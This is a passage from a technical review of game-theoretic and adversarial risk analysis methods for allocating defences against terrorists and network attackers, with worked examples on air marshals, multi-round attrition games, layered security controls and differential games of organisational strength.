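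The second expert's ranking explains the larger drop. It put Houston fourth and Philadelphia last, although Philadelphia has more people and a higher expected property loss. No positive weights on those two attributes could produce that order, so the unobserved attribute had to account for it. Houston has more flights and busier bridges, so the fuller model could explain the ranking with those attributes instead. A large weight on the unobserved attribute therefore suggests that the list of objectives is incomplete.

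The method scores the unobserved attribute independently for each target, so it cannot represent a hidden interest that would make many targets more appealing at once, such as an interest in everything connected with one company. The rankings also depend on the experts' judgment, and the experts may all have the same wrong idea of what the attacker wants.

### Simulating the attacker's decision

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, introduced a framework in which the defender does not look for an equilibrium. The defender treats the attack as an uncertain event, as in probabilistic risk analysis, but estimates its probability by simulating the attacker's decision. According to Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the analyst must state beliefs about the opponent's utilities, capabilities, probabilities and type of strategic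 calculation.

Rios and Rios Insua give an example in which the defender decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking, neither knowing the other's choice. On the defender's utility scale, an uneventful outcome is worth 80 with marshals and 100 without them, and a successful hijacking is worth 0 or 10. The defender thinks an attempt would succeed 10 per cent of the time with marshals and 80 per cent without, but still needs the probability of an attempt.

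The defender believes that the threat comes from one of two classes of attacker. Class I, with probability 0.8, is able to think through the defender's problem. The simulation for this class has three stages:

1. The analyst draws the utilities and success probabilities that the attacker might attribute to the defender, along with a guess at how likely the defender thinks an attack is. Nothing is known about that guess, so any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The analyst then finds the defender's best choice for each of 10,000 draws.
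2. The share of draws in which marshals are the best choice becomes an estimate of how strongly the attacker expects marshals. The analyst puts a distribution around this share to allow for error.
3. The analyst draws an expectation from that distribution, draws the attacker's own utilities and estimates of success, and finds the attacker's best choice. Over another 10,000 draws, the attacker attempts a hijacking 84 per cent of the time.

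For Class II, the defender knows nothing about how the attacker reasons and assumes the attacker thinks marshals are about 75 per cent likely. The third stage then gives a 39 per cent chance of an attempt. Weighting the classes gives an overall probability of an attempt of 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. At that probability, the defender's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them, so the defender uses them.

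Marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt exceeds about 31 per cent, as it does for both classes. An expert who was confident that the probability was above a third would have made the same choice without any simulation. The simulation is more useful when the probability changes with the defence, because the defender can then use one set of beliefs about the attacker to forecast the probability under each defence. It can also include things that the attacker may know and the defender doesn't, such as the result of the test in Brown and Cox's example.

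Rios and Rios Insua also reject the shortcut of making the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for the attacker. If the guard is at target 1 with probability 0.4, a contrary attacker's expected utility is 2.4 for attacking target 1 and 3.2 for attacking target 2. The shortcut would put 43 per cent of attacks on target 1, but an attacker who maximises expected utility would always choose target 2. In their approach, the attack probabilities come only from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. Real attackers also make mistakes, so a rule that allows some inferior choices may still predict better.

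Their other example shows how much the outcome can depend on what the defender believes about the attacker's beliefs. A defender has secretly split its resources equally between two sites, and thinks the attacker overestimates the share at site 1. An attack on a site fails with a probability equal to the share of resources there. The recommended plan is to move 15 per cent of the total from site 1 to site 2 in full view of the attacker, which leaves site 2 with 65 per cent. The simulation gives a 94 per cent chance that the attacker then chooses site 2, so the defence succeeds about 63 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. But if the attacker knows the true split, it attacks site 1 and the defence succeeds only 35 per cent of the time.

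### The regress and where to stop it

In the marshals example, the attacker's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do, which depends on what it thinks the defender expects of the attacker, and so on. An equilibrium ends this regress by requiring each side's expectations to match the other's behaviour. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender models as many levels of this reasoning as the available information allows, then uses a distribution that favours no answer for the last level, such as the range from 0 to 1 in the first stage above. If changing that distribution changes the recommended defence, the defender needs more intelligence before acting.

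Level-k reasoning instead assumes that people take only a few steps of reasoning about each other. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game cannot observe the guard. A naive attacker strikes target 1, which is more valuable. An attacker who thinks one step further expects the guard to be there and strikes target 2. If the defender considers these two types equally likely, the expected loss is 3 from guarding target 1 and 5 from guarding target 2, so the defender should always guard target 1. The expected loss of 3 is lower than the equilibrium loss of 3.75, but the defender loses 6 if the attacker is the type who thinks one step further.

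Here too, the best plan changes abruptly when the probability of a naive attacker crosses 0.375. Putting a prior over levels of reasoning replaces uncertainty about the attacker's values with uncertainty about how the attacker reasons, but it doesn't make the best plan any less sensitive.

*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of such a prior in a simulated game. A traveller, such as a convoy commander, moves through a six-by-six grid, incurring a penalty for each road and collecting a reward at each new junction. At every step, an opponent can cut the reward at one neighbouring junction by 30 per cent. A level-0 opponent targets the best junction. A level-1 opponent expects the traveller to avoid that junction, so usually targets the second best. The traveller first treats every probability of facing a level-0 opponent as equally plausible, then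 revises this belief during the game.

Over 100 simulated networks, the average reward was about 70 with no opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Accounting for an opponent raised the reward by nearly 5 points when one was present and lowered it by about the same amount when there was none. The more sophisticated level-1 opponent did less harm than the level-0 opponent in every comparison. However, the traveller's model always allowed for the kind of opponent present, so the experiment does not measure how much reward would be lost against an opponent who reasons in another way.

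### Planning for a set of attackers

Robust optimisation drops the probabilities. It takes a stated set of possible attackers and applies the worst-case rule that Brown and Cox recommended. A related rule minimises regret, which is the loss from a plan minus the loss from the best plan for the attacker who appears. The table applies these rules to the two-type game.

| Probability of guarding target 1 | Loss to contrary attacker | Loss to like-minded attacker | Rule that selects this plan |
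|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 2.00 | 6.67 | Expected loss, if q is above 0.625 |
| 0.516 | 3.09 | 4.84 | Smallest maximum regret |
| 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | Smallest worst-case loss; expected loss, if q is below 0.625 |

The worst-case rule keeps c at 0.625 even if the defender is 99 per cent sure that the attacker is contrary, when the expected-loss plan would lose only 2.05. The regret rule gives up some protection against the like-minded attacker to do better against the contrary one.

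The robust plan depends on which attacker values the defender considers possible. If the defender is certain that the attacker values target 2 at 8 and target 1 at between 3 and 5, the robust plan is c = 0.385 and the loss is at most 2.31. If the attacker's true value for target 1 is 5.1, the attacker switches to target 1 and the loss is 6.15. A wider range guards against such errors, but it increases the defender's loss when the true value is between 3 and 5.

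A compromise is to plan for the worst case within a range of probabilities. A defender who knows only that q is between 0.65 and 0.8 can choose c = 1/3, since that plan has the lowest expected loss throughout the range. If the range is 0.5 to 0.8, the worst case is the lowest possible q, and the defender returns to c = 0.625.

Risk aversion offers another compromise. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies games in which both sides use scoring rules that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. The uncertainty in these games comes from the environment, but a defender can apply the same kind of rule to uncertainty about the attacker's type. One such rule, the entropic measure, would score a plan in the two-type game by

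(1/θ) ln[q exp(θ × 6c) + (1 − q) exp(θ × 10(1 − c))]

where a larger θ means more risk aversion. The best plan no longer jumps. With θ = 0.5, the best c falls gradually from 0.625 when q is 0.625 to 0.55 when q is 0.75 and 0.41 when q is 0.9, and it reaches 1/3 only when q is about 0.945. As θ approaches zero, the jump returns, and as θ grows, the plan approaches the worst-case one. The defender still has to supply q, and now θ as well.

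The game is harder to solve when the attacker is risk-averse. Such an attacker may strictly prefer to randomise over several targets, so the method of checking one target at a time no longer works. Sinha proved that even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard, so here too no known method is fast in the worst case.

Sinha also applied the model to anti-poaching patrols, using 1,592 elephant location records from Lobéké National Park. More risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more of the ten areas, and the best patrols concentrated on the areas that elephants used most. On later records not used in the planning, plans that allowed for risk did essentially no worse than risk-neutral ones. They gained most when each patrol could cover only one area and the poachers were strongly risk-averse, but the gain was close to zero when patrols could visit several areas.

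### Attackers who may ignore the defences

All these methods assume that the attacker responds to the defence, or to a guess about it. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, allow for one who doesn't. With probability s, the attacker sees the defences and strikes wherever the expected damage is greatest. Otherwise, it strikes each target with a fixed probability that the defender knows. The expected loss from one attack is

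s × (largest pᵢxᵢ) + (1 − s) × (sum of hᵢpᵢxᵢ)

where xᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢ is the chance that an attack there succeeds and hᵢ is the fixed probability of an attack.

Shan and Zhuang used estimates of property loss for 47 American urban areas and a real budget of 675 million dollars. In one case, the attacker who ignores defences is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. A defender who plans for that attacker spends the whole budget on those two cities, while one who plans for an attacker who responds to defences spreads it over six cities so that the expected damage is the same in each. Their figures give these expected losses, in millions of dollars.

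| | Attacker responds to defences | Attacker ignores defences |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan for a responsive attacker** | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| **Plan for an attacker who ignores defences** | 57.0 | 7.5 |

Wrongly assuming that the attacker responds to defences costs an extra 13.4 million, while wrongly assuming that the attacker ignores them costs an extra 36.1 million because it leaves San Francisco undefended. The defender should therefore plan for a responsive attacker unless the chance that the attacker ignores defences is above 73 per cent. This was the lowest threshold in the twelve main cases. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget, the threshold stayed above 58 per cent, though they also constructed an extreme case in which it was below 50 per cent.

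The mistakes led to about equal losses in Banks and Ceyhan's grid game, where the opponent could take only 30 per cent of one reward at a time. The asymmetry in Shan and Zhuang's model comes from cities left unprotected.

Two features of the model favour the plan for a responsive attacker. First, the responsive attacker values targets as the government does, so the government never has to guess its goals. Second, Shan and Zhuang assume that each extra dollar cuts the remaining expected damage at a target by the same percentage. Under this assumption, if an attacker who ignores defences is equally likely to strike any of the 47 areas, the same plan minimises both the average and the largest expected damage. The plan for a responsive attacker is then also the best plan against one who ignores defences.

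In *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, Nikoofal and Gümüs model a non-strategic attacker that ignores the defences when choosing a target but adjusts its effort once it has chosen. They found that learning whether the attacker is strategic is generally worth more to the defender than learning which target a non-strategic attacker prefers, and that both kinds of information lose their value when the budget is large enough. Their evidence that non-strategic attackers exist is weak. They note that New York and Boston were among the cities that received the most federal security grants, yet the attacks of 11 September 2001 struck New York and began partly in Boston. But the grants they count run from 2000 to 2008, mostly after the attacks.

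In *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, Wang (2013) modelled uncertainty about the attacker's capabilities as well as goals, and found that a defender who is very unsure what the attacker can do generally has little use for a precise estimate of what the attacker wants. Such a defender may do better to investigate something other than the attacker's goals.

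## Games played over several rounds

In most of the models so far, the game ends after one round of attacks. After a real attack, the defender still has to protect whatever is left, against an attacker whose options and goals may have changed. A plan that limits the damage from the next attack can leave the defender poorly prepared for later ones.

A game with several rounds needs a state, such as the targets still standing, the barriers already built or the attacker's current priorities. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and what both players do. The continuation value of a state is the payoff a player expects from that point to the end of the game if both players play as well as they can.

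Backward induction finds the best plan by starting with the last round. Because no round follows it, the analyst can solve it as a one-round game for each state the players could be in. The solutions give the continuation values for the previous round, where each player adds the immediate payoff to the continuation value of the next state. The analyst repeats this until reaching the first round.

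### Two rounds with one guard

Suppose the players repeat the zero-sum game with one guard and two targets worth 10 and 6. A successful attack removes the target from the game, and the guard can move between rounds. If both targets survive round one, the one-round solution applies and the defender expects to lose 3.75 in round two. If only one survives, the guard stays there and the defender loses nothing more.

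Let c be the probability of guarding target 1 in round one. The expected losses over both rounds are

attack on target 1: 10(1 − c) + 3.75c = 10 − 6.25c

attack on target 2: 6c + 3.75(1 − c) = 3.75 + 2.25c

These are equal when c is about 0.735, and the expected loss is then 5.40. A short-sighted defender would keep c at 0.625. An attacker who looks ahead would respond by striking target 1 first, causing a two-round loss of 6.09.

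If either target is lost in round one, the defender loses 3.75 less in round two, because the guard can then protect the other target all the time. The net loss is therefore 6.25 for target 1 and 2.25 for target 2. Target 1 is now almost three times as important as target 2, so the guard spends more time there. More rounds strengthen this effect, as the next table shows for a game in which both targets are still standing.

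| Rounds left | Probability of guarding target 1 | Expected loss to the end of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 5.40 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 5.93 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 6.00 |

With four rounds left, the defender leaves target 2 almost unprotected. The attacker has enough attempts that it will probably destroy one of the targets, and the defender would rather lose the less valuable one. This strategy depends on a destroyed target staying destroyed in later rounds. If the defender could rebuild it before the next round, each round would be a separate game, with c at 0.625 and an expected loss of 3.75.

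### The attrition game

*Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) solves a more general game, with any number of assets and payoffs that need not be zero-sum. The first version of the paper covered a single attack, so the payoffs had no continuation values. The latest version adds further rounds in which successful attacks remove assets, and includes continuation values in the payoffs.

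At the start of each round, the defender commits to a probability of protecting each surviving asset. The attacker sees these probabilities and strikes one asset. The defender then sees which assets remain and commits again, instead of announcing a plan for the whole game in advance. Game theorists call the solution a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, because the defender leads in every round and responds to the current state.

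Let S be the set of surviving assets and V(S) the attacker's continuation value when they all survive. Destroying asset n brings the attacker an immediate reward R and leaves the set S − n. Striking it while it is protected costs C and leaves the set unchanged. If δ is the weight on the next round, between 0 and 1, the two outcomes are worth

asset destroyed: R + δV(S − n)

asset protected: −C + δV(S)

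With these adjusted payoffs, each round has the form of a one-round game. The analyst can often solve that game with a formula, after checking that no plan steering the attacker to fewer targets would do better.

Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives R + C − δ[V(S) − V(S − n)], the amount by which protection hurts the attacker. In a single round this is R + C, which is normally positive. With later rounds it becomes negative if the attacker would lose more in future by destroying the asset than it gains now, and protecting the asset then makes it a more attractive target.

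Iqbal and colleagues give an example with three assets, two equally weighted rounds and one protective resource. The attacker gains 1 by destroying asset 1 and loses nothing if that asset is protected. It gains 4 by destroying asset 2 or asset 3, but loses 7 if its target is protected. If asset 1 is gone by round two, the attacker has to strike one of the others, each protected half the time, and expects to lose 1.5. If all three assets remain, it expects to gain 0.62. Destroying asset 1 in round one therefore gains the attacker 1 immediately but lowers its expected payoff in round two by 2.12.

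A short-sighted defender would protect asset 1 with probability 0.38 and assets 2 and 3 with probability 0.31 each. The best first-round plan leaves asset 1 unprotected, protects assets 2 and 3 with probability 0.45 each, and leaves a tenth of the resource unused. Using that tenth on asset 1 would lead the attacker to strike asset 1. Using it on asset 3 would lead the attacker to strike one of the other two, which would be worse for the defender, and using it on asset 2 would gain nothing. The plan gives the defender an expected payoff of 3.41 over both rounds, compared with 2.43 for a defender who is short-sighted in round one. Both figures rely on the usual assumption that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is best for the defender, which here is asset 3.

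The best plan also depends on the weight, δ, that the players put on the second round. As δ rises past 0.47, the probability of protecting asset 1 drops from 0.29 to zero.

This result holds only if the attacker must strike in every round. An attacker who can wait will never accept the expected loss of 1.5, so it loses less by destroying asset 1. The defender's best first-round plan is then to use the whole resource and protect asset 1 with probability 0.35. Iqbal and colleagues searched several thousand random two-round games in which the attacker could wait, and found none in which protection made an asset more attractive. They consider forced attacks a natural assumption in combat but a doubtful one for poaching, where the attacker loses little by staying at home. Most terrorist groups can also wait, so the reversal may have little relevance to them. The result for the game with one guard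 does not depend on forced attacks, because the attacker there never gains by waiting.

### Defences that carry over

Some defences, such as walls, last from one round to the next, unlike the guard in these examples, who starts afresh each time. In *Modeling cumulative defensive resource allocation against a strategic attacker* (2018), Shan and Zhuang study a defender who receives a limited budget in each period and divides it among several targets. They compare short-sighted and long-sighted defenders, with and without defences that carry over. They find that when more of the defence carries over, this can lead the defender to spend less on already defended targets from the second period onwards, and to defend more targets.

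A small invented example shows why. An attack would cause damage of 10 at target 1 and 6 at target 2. The defender has 4 units of money to spend in each round, and each unit spent on a target cuts the damage there by 1. The attacker always strikes where the damage would be greatest. In round one, the defender spends all 4 units on target 1, reducing the damage there to 6. The table shows the best use of the second round's budget.

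| Protection that survives to round two | Spent on target 1 | Spent on target 2 | Damage from the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Half | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Short-sighted and long-sighted defenders would make the same choices here, since the best plan for round one is also a good start for round two. Their choices differ when the defender can choose how long the protection lasts. Suppose one target faces damage of 10 in each of two rounds, and the defender has four units to spend per round. Each unit spent on guards cuts the damage by 1 for one round, while each unit spent on barriers in round one cuts it by 0.7 in both rounds. A short-sighted defender buys guards twice and loses 6 + 6 = 12. A long-sighted one buys barriers first and guards second, and loses 7.2 + 3.2 = 10.4. Barriers are the better first purchase as long as a loss in round two counts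 for at least 43 per cent as much as a loss in round one.

Both examples assume that money reduces damage at a known rate. To test whether more defensive money makes attacks less likely to succeed, Shan and Zhuang combined attacks in the Global Terrorism Database with grants that American cities received from 2004 to 2012 under the federal Urban Area Security Initiative. The results were mixed, which they attributed to the scarcity of terrorism data, so the rate remains an assumption. The comparison would be difficult even with more data, because the initiative gives more money to cities that the government considers at greater risk.

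### Attackers who change route after failing

An attacker may also make a series of decisions within a single attack. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) models a computer network with several routes to one critical system. Each route has a series of security controls, and the attacker has to get past all the controls on one route in order. After each attempt, the attacker sees whether it worked and can continue on that route or switch to another. In the main version of the model, the chance of getting past a control never rises after a failed attempt, and enough failures lock the attacker out of that control.

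The defender moves only once, before the attack, by dividing a fixed amount of delay among the controls. An attacker who reaches the system after time t receives exp(−λt), where λ measures the attacker's impatience. This payoff is 1 for immediate success and falls toward zero as the attack takes longer.

In one example, each route has a single control and every attempt takes the same time. The first attempt on route A succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6. Route B allows only one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.7. The attacker tries A first, moves to B if that fails, and returns to A if B fails too.

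A defender who assumes that the attacker will stay on one route can strengthen the wrong one. Suppose that the attacker can try each of two routes once, with a 60 per cent chance of success on A and 50 per cent on B, and that delay doesn't matter. The defender can cut the chance on A to 50 per cent or the chance on B to 10 per cent, but not both. The table shows the attacker's overall chance of success, using invented figures.

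| Defence | Attacker stays on one route | Attacker can switch |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 60% | 80% |
| Strengthen A | 50% | 75% |
| Strengthen B | 60% | 64% |

Strengthening A is better against an attacker who stays on one route, because it weakens the attacker's best option. If the attacker can switch, strengthening B is better because it removes most of the value of a second attempt. A defender who wrongly assumes a fixed route strengthens A and expects a 50 per cent risk, but faces 75 per cent. Strengthening B would have reduced the risk to 64 per cent.

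Ling and colleagues proved that an attacker who never switches can do arbitrarily worse than the best attacker. They also found that never switching is best when each route has only one control and failed attempts never reduce the chance that the next one will succeed, for example when the attacker is eliminating possibilities from a finite list.

Their experiments also tested a different mistake, assuming that the attacker is greedy. A greedy attacker can switch routes, but always makes the attempt with the best immediate prospects and ignores the controls further along. Each simulated network had three, five or eight routes, each with three controls. In one setting with eight routes, a defender who planned for a greedy attacker expected the attacker's payoff to be 0.16. The best attacker obtained 0.70 against that defence, but only 0.39 against a defence designed for the best attacker.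 Across the 15 settings in which repeated failures sharply reduced the chance of success, planning for the wrong attacker multiplied the best attacker's payoff by 1.2 to 2.6.

Each figure averages only five randomly generated networks. The search for a defence against the greedy attacker may also have missed the best one, which could account for some of the difference. *How Deep Is Your Defense-in-Depth?*, an earlier paper by Ling, Černý and colleagues (2025), gives an example of how the mistake can do so much harm. All but one of the routes look promising at first but end at a control that nobody can pass. A greedy attacker wastes time on these dead ends, so a defender who expects one uses almost the whole budget to make them slower. The best attacker ignores them and takes the remaining route, which the defender has barely protected.

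Ling and colleagues use the Gittins index to find the best attack without listing every possible sequence of events. The index is a score that ranks options whose prospects change as someone tries them. Each route's score depends only on that route and the attempts made on it so far, and the attacker always continues on the route with the highest score.

For a single control whose chance of success never rises after a failure, the index has a simple form. Imagine offering the attacker a sure payment g to abandon the route. If the attacker makes one attempt first, it receives 1 if the attempt succeeds, with probability p, and g if it fails. Either result comes after a delay that multiplies its value by β. The index is the payment at which the attacker is indifferent:

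g = β[p + (1 − p)g], so g = βp ÷ (1 − β(1 − p))

With β = 0.9, the chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the earlier example have indices of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84. The attacker therefore tries A, then B, then A again.

Real networks often have routes that share a step or rejoin later. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends the index to many networks of this kind. Treating such routes as separate can seriously underestimate the attacker. In one example, the attacker can take a slow but certain route or pass one shared control that opens up 20 quicker but unreliable routes. If the model makes the attacker pass the control again for each of the 20 routes, the slow route appears best, with a payoff of 0.08. The best attacker passes the control only once and obtains 0.18.

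In both models, the attacker knows every chance of success and the defender does nothing once the attack has begun. If the defender could move resources in response to failed attempts, the state would also have to include the defender's observations and choices.

### Goals that change between rounds

The goals in all these games stay fixed, and only the attacker's opportunities change. An analyst can represent a contingent goal by including the attacker's priorities in the state, with a transition rule for how events change them. Paté-Cornell's *Games, Risks, and Analytics* compares four models, two of which concern national security under changing conditions. One simulates a government and a terrorist group taking turns, to compare the stabilising effects of short-term and long-term government strategies. The other evaluates American strategies to prevent or delay a nuclear weapons programme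 in a country whose intent and capabilities both change.

Related work at Stanford, *Analysis of national strategies for combating the proliferation of nuclear weapons*, models intent and capability with Bayesian networks and semi-Markov decision processes. A Bayesian network gives the probability of each uncertain quantity for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on. A semi-Markov decision process models repeated choices in which the time spent in each state can vary. The analysis scores each strategy by its expected cost and the level of military conflict it leads to. *Analysis of National Strategies to Counter a Country's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Caswell, Howard and Paté-Cornell, 2011) similarly looks for the strategy with the lowest combined cost of the action and its consequences, using Iran as a case study.

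If a countermeasure can change an attacker's intent, it may be a bad first move even when it works in the current round. In an invented two-round example, a country has a 10 per cent chance of completing a weapon in any round if its intent is weak and a 50 per cent chance if its intent is strong. Outside pressure halves that chance for the current round. But if the country starts with weak intent, pressure in round one raises the chance of strong intent in round two from 20 to 60 per cent.

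In round two the defender has no later rounds to consider, so it should apply pressure whatever the country's intent. The chance of completion in that round is 0.05 if intent is weak and 0.25 if it is strong. Working back to round one gives these probabilities.

| Choice in round one | Weapon completed in round one | Weapon completed by the end of round two |
|---|---|---|
| Apply pressure | 5% | 21% |
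| Hold back | 10% | 18% |

A short-sighted defender applies pressure at once, but a long-sighted one waits until round two. The long-sighted defender would also apply pressure at once if the chance of pressure producing strong intent were below about 44 per cent. The recommendation therefore depends on this transition probability, which is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a country's intent would have been under a different policy.

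The example also assumes that the defender's choice does not depend on seeing the country's intent. In a longer game, the best choice in the middle rounds might well depend on it. A defender who cannot observe intent has to assign a probability to each possible intent and revise these probabilities as events unfold, so they become part of the game's state.

### How the number of states limits the method

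Backward induction requires solving every state the game could reach, and the number of states grows rapidly with the number of assets. In the game of Iqbal and colleagues, each of N assets is either standing or destroyed, so a game with H rounds can require up to H(2ᴺ − 1) one-round solutions. The maximum for five rounds is 5,115 solutions with 10 assets and more than 5 million with 20. With the 47 urban areas in Shan and Zhuang's model of attackers who may ignore defences, even one round would have about 140 trillion states.

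Carryover makes the problem worse because the state has to record how much protection each target has. Twenty targets with five possible levels of protection each have about 95 trillion combinations. If the attacker's priorities can take three forms, that number triples. A probability that the defender revises after each event can take any value between 0 and 1, so the analyst has to approximate it with a limited number of values or find a formula that covers them all.

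Some games have a structure that lets the analyst avoid most of this work. If all the targets are identical, the analyst needs to know only how many are left, so a game with 20 targets has 21 states instead of about a million. The Gittins index lets Ling and colleagues handle 100 routes, although a full list of states would have about 15¹⁰⁰ entries. Tan and colleagues' index method took less than 15 seconds on each test network, while a standard solver that works through the states finished none of them within 15 minutes.

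These shortcuts fail if the structure changes even slightly. The index method works when completing any one of several branches is enough for the attacker. Tan and colleagues proved that finding the best attack is NP-hard if some parts of the network require the attacker to complete every branch. Analysts can also use rules of thumb, as *Multi-period Defensive Resource Allocation Considering Equity and Possibly Non-strategic Attackers* does alongside backward induction, but these may miss the best plan. Continuous-time models reduce the state to one or two quantities, such as an organisation's strength, but ignore the differences between individual targets.

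## Continuous-time games with linear states

In a differential game both sides act continuously, and a differential equation describes how their actions change the state. This suits an organisation that recruits, raises money and comes under pressure every day better than a game played in rounds does. The state is usually the organisation's strength x, which can stand for its members, weapons, money and supporters. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, called it a "stock of terror capacity" and compared it with pollution, which a government controls by occasional clean-ups and steady work to limit new emissions.

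### The shadow price of strength

Suppose at first that only the defender makes choices. The organisation grows by recruitment at rate g, and the defender's effort u removes βu units of strength a year:

dx/dt = gx − βu

Each unit of strength does harm c a year. Effort u adds a loss of u²/2, so each further unit of effort adds more than the last. The defender wants to minimise the total of cx + u²/2 over all future time, discounted at a rate ρ that exceeds g.

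Effort today also reduces harm in every later year, so the defender needs to know what a unit of strength will cost in the long run. This amount is the costate, or shadow price, λ. The Hamiltonian adds the cost at the present moment to the current change in strength, valued at the shadow price:

H = cx + u²/2 + λ(gx − βu)

Nguyen (2016), in *Differential Games and Applications to Counter-Terrorism*, describes the standard method, Pontryagin's principle, by which the defender chooses the u that minimises H at each moment. Setting the derivative u − βλ to zero gives u = βλ. The price itself follows

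dλ/dt = ρλ − ∂H/∂x = (ρ − g)λ − c

λ moves away exponentially from the value that makes the right-hand side zero, unless it starts there. Megahed (2017), in *The development of a differential game related to terrorism*, rules out such paths by requiring the discounted value of the organisation's strength to approach zero as time goes to infinity. That leaves the constant solution λ = c/(ρ − g).

A direct calculation gives the same answer. One extra unit of strength today grows to e^(gt) units after t years and causes harm of ce^(gt) a year, which the defender discounts by e^(−ρt). Adding up the discounted harm over all future years gives c/(ρ − g). If g were as large as ρ, the sum would be infinite.

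The next table uses c = 1, ρ = 10 per cent and β = 0.1. The last column gives the strength at which the defender's effort exactly offsets recruitment.

| Growth rate g | Shadow price | Best effort | Strength held steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 7.5% | 40 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 9% | 100 | 10 | 11.1 |

Raising g from 5 to 7.5 per cent doubles the price, and raising g from 5 to 9 per cent multiplies the price by five. The recommended effort therefore depends on the gap between the organisation's growth rate and the discount rate. Both are uncertain, since the organisation is secret and the discount rate is partly a political judgement.

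### Why the effort ignores current strength

Strength enters the Hamiltonian only through cx and λgx. Neither term contains u, so strength does not affect the best effort for a given λ. It does not affect λ either, because the derivative of a linear term is a constant. With g at 5 per cent, the defender's effort is 2 whether the organisation's strength is 5 or 500. In both cases, one more unit of effort removes 0.1 units of strength, and each unit removed saves 20.

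An organisation that starts at a strength of 5 grows to about 16 in 50 years, and the defender's effort stays constant throughout. One that starts at 3 reaches zero after 28 years. Its strength in the equation then becomes negative, which is impossible, but the model counts this as a benefit to the defender. If the analyst rules out negative strength, the best effort depends on strength for any organisation that starts below 4. Removing a unit of strength prevents harm only until the organisation would have disappeared anyway, so it is worth less to the defender. The best initial effort is about 1.9 against a strength of 3 and 1.2 against a strength of 1, and it falls to zero as the organisation nears its end.

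A time limit lowers the price too. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) mentions a presidential term as one possible horizon. A defender who counts only the harm over the next T years starts with a price of

λ = c(1 − e^(−(ρ − g)T)) ÷ (ρ − g)

For a four-year term this is 3.6 instead of 20, so the initial effort is 0.36 instead of 2. The effort then changes with time, but still not with strength.

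Since the players have no use for information about strength, they lose nothing by fixing their plans in advance. In linear-state games where both sides act continuously, the open-loop and feedback Nash equilibria are therefore the same. Sadana, Reddy and Zaccour (2020), in *Open-loop and feedback Nash equilibrium in scalar linear-state differential games*, tested how far this result extends. Their example is a firm that makes security decisions continuously while a hacker attacks it only occasionally. The two equilibria still coincide if the attack dates are given, but they differ if the hacker chooses the dates. The hacker then attacks at most once in the open-loop equilibrium and at most twice in the feedback one.

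The linear form makes explicit solutions possible, but it rules out responses that depend on the state. In one model in the 2019 review, the defender can use aggressive "fire" tactics, which cost less but may help the organisation, or precise "water" tactics. The best amount of fire rises with the organisation's strength, and against a weak enough organisation the defender uses only water. *Optimal control of counter-terrorism tactics* (2025) suggests that costs should rise more than proportionally with the number of terrorists, because members share information and work together. Removing one member of a large group would then save more than removing one from a small group.

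Such models are usually harder to solve. In Nguyen's example, recruitment effort multiplies the number of existing members, and the analyst has to compute the path numerically. *Differential Terror Queue Games* compares open-loop and closed-loop play using data on attacks and counter-terrorism staffing, and its costates also have to be solved numerically.

### A government against a terrorist organisation

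Novak, Feichtinger and Leitmann (2010) let both sides make choices in a linear-state game. The organisation's strength follows

dx/dt = gx − h(u, v)

where u is the defender's effort, v is the intensity of attacks and h is the strength the organisation loses each year. Attacks use up people and weapons and expose members to arrest. Megahed explains the usual assumptions about h. Extra counter-terrorism effort has diminishing returns, more intense attacks cause disproportionately large losses, and effort works better against an organisation that is attacking, because active members are easier to find than hidden ones.

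Gou, Huang and Wang (2021), in *A Linear-quadratic Mean-Field Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Game with Random Exit Time*, use the same form of game with two terrorist organisations. With one organisation, the players maximise the discounted totals of

defender: ωh(u, v) − cx − kv − au

organisation: σx + bv

The defender gains ω from each unit of strength destroyed, and loses c from each unit that remains, k from each unit of attack intensity and a from each unit of effort. The organisation values its strength at σ and its attacks at b. It must discount the future at a rate μ greater than g. Otherwise, as the 2019 review points out, it would accumulate strength forever and never attack.

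Both shadow prices are again constant. Destroying a unit of strength is worth P = ω + c/(ρ − g) to the defender and costs the organisation Q = σ/(μ − g). Apart from amounts that the starting strength fixes, the whole game reduces to a one-round game with these yearly payoffs:

defender: Ph(u, v) − kv − au

organisation: bv − Qh(u, v)

*A terrorism-based differential game* gives explicit solutions when h is a power of u times a power of v. In an invented example with h = v²√u, P = 30, Q = 20, a = 15 and b = 40, the defender's best response to attacks v is effort u = v⁴, and the organisation's best response is v = 1/√u. The defender therefore works harder when attacks increase, and the organisation attacks less when the defender works harder. In the Nash equilibrium, u = v = 1.

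Oddly, this form of h implies that an organisation that stops attacking loses no strength, however hard the defender works. The model therefore leaves out arrests of inactive members.

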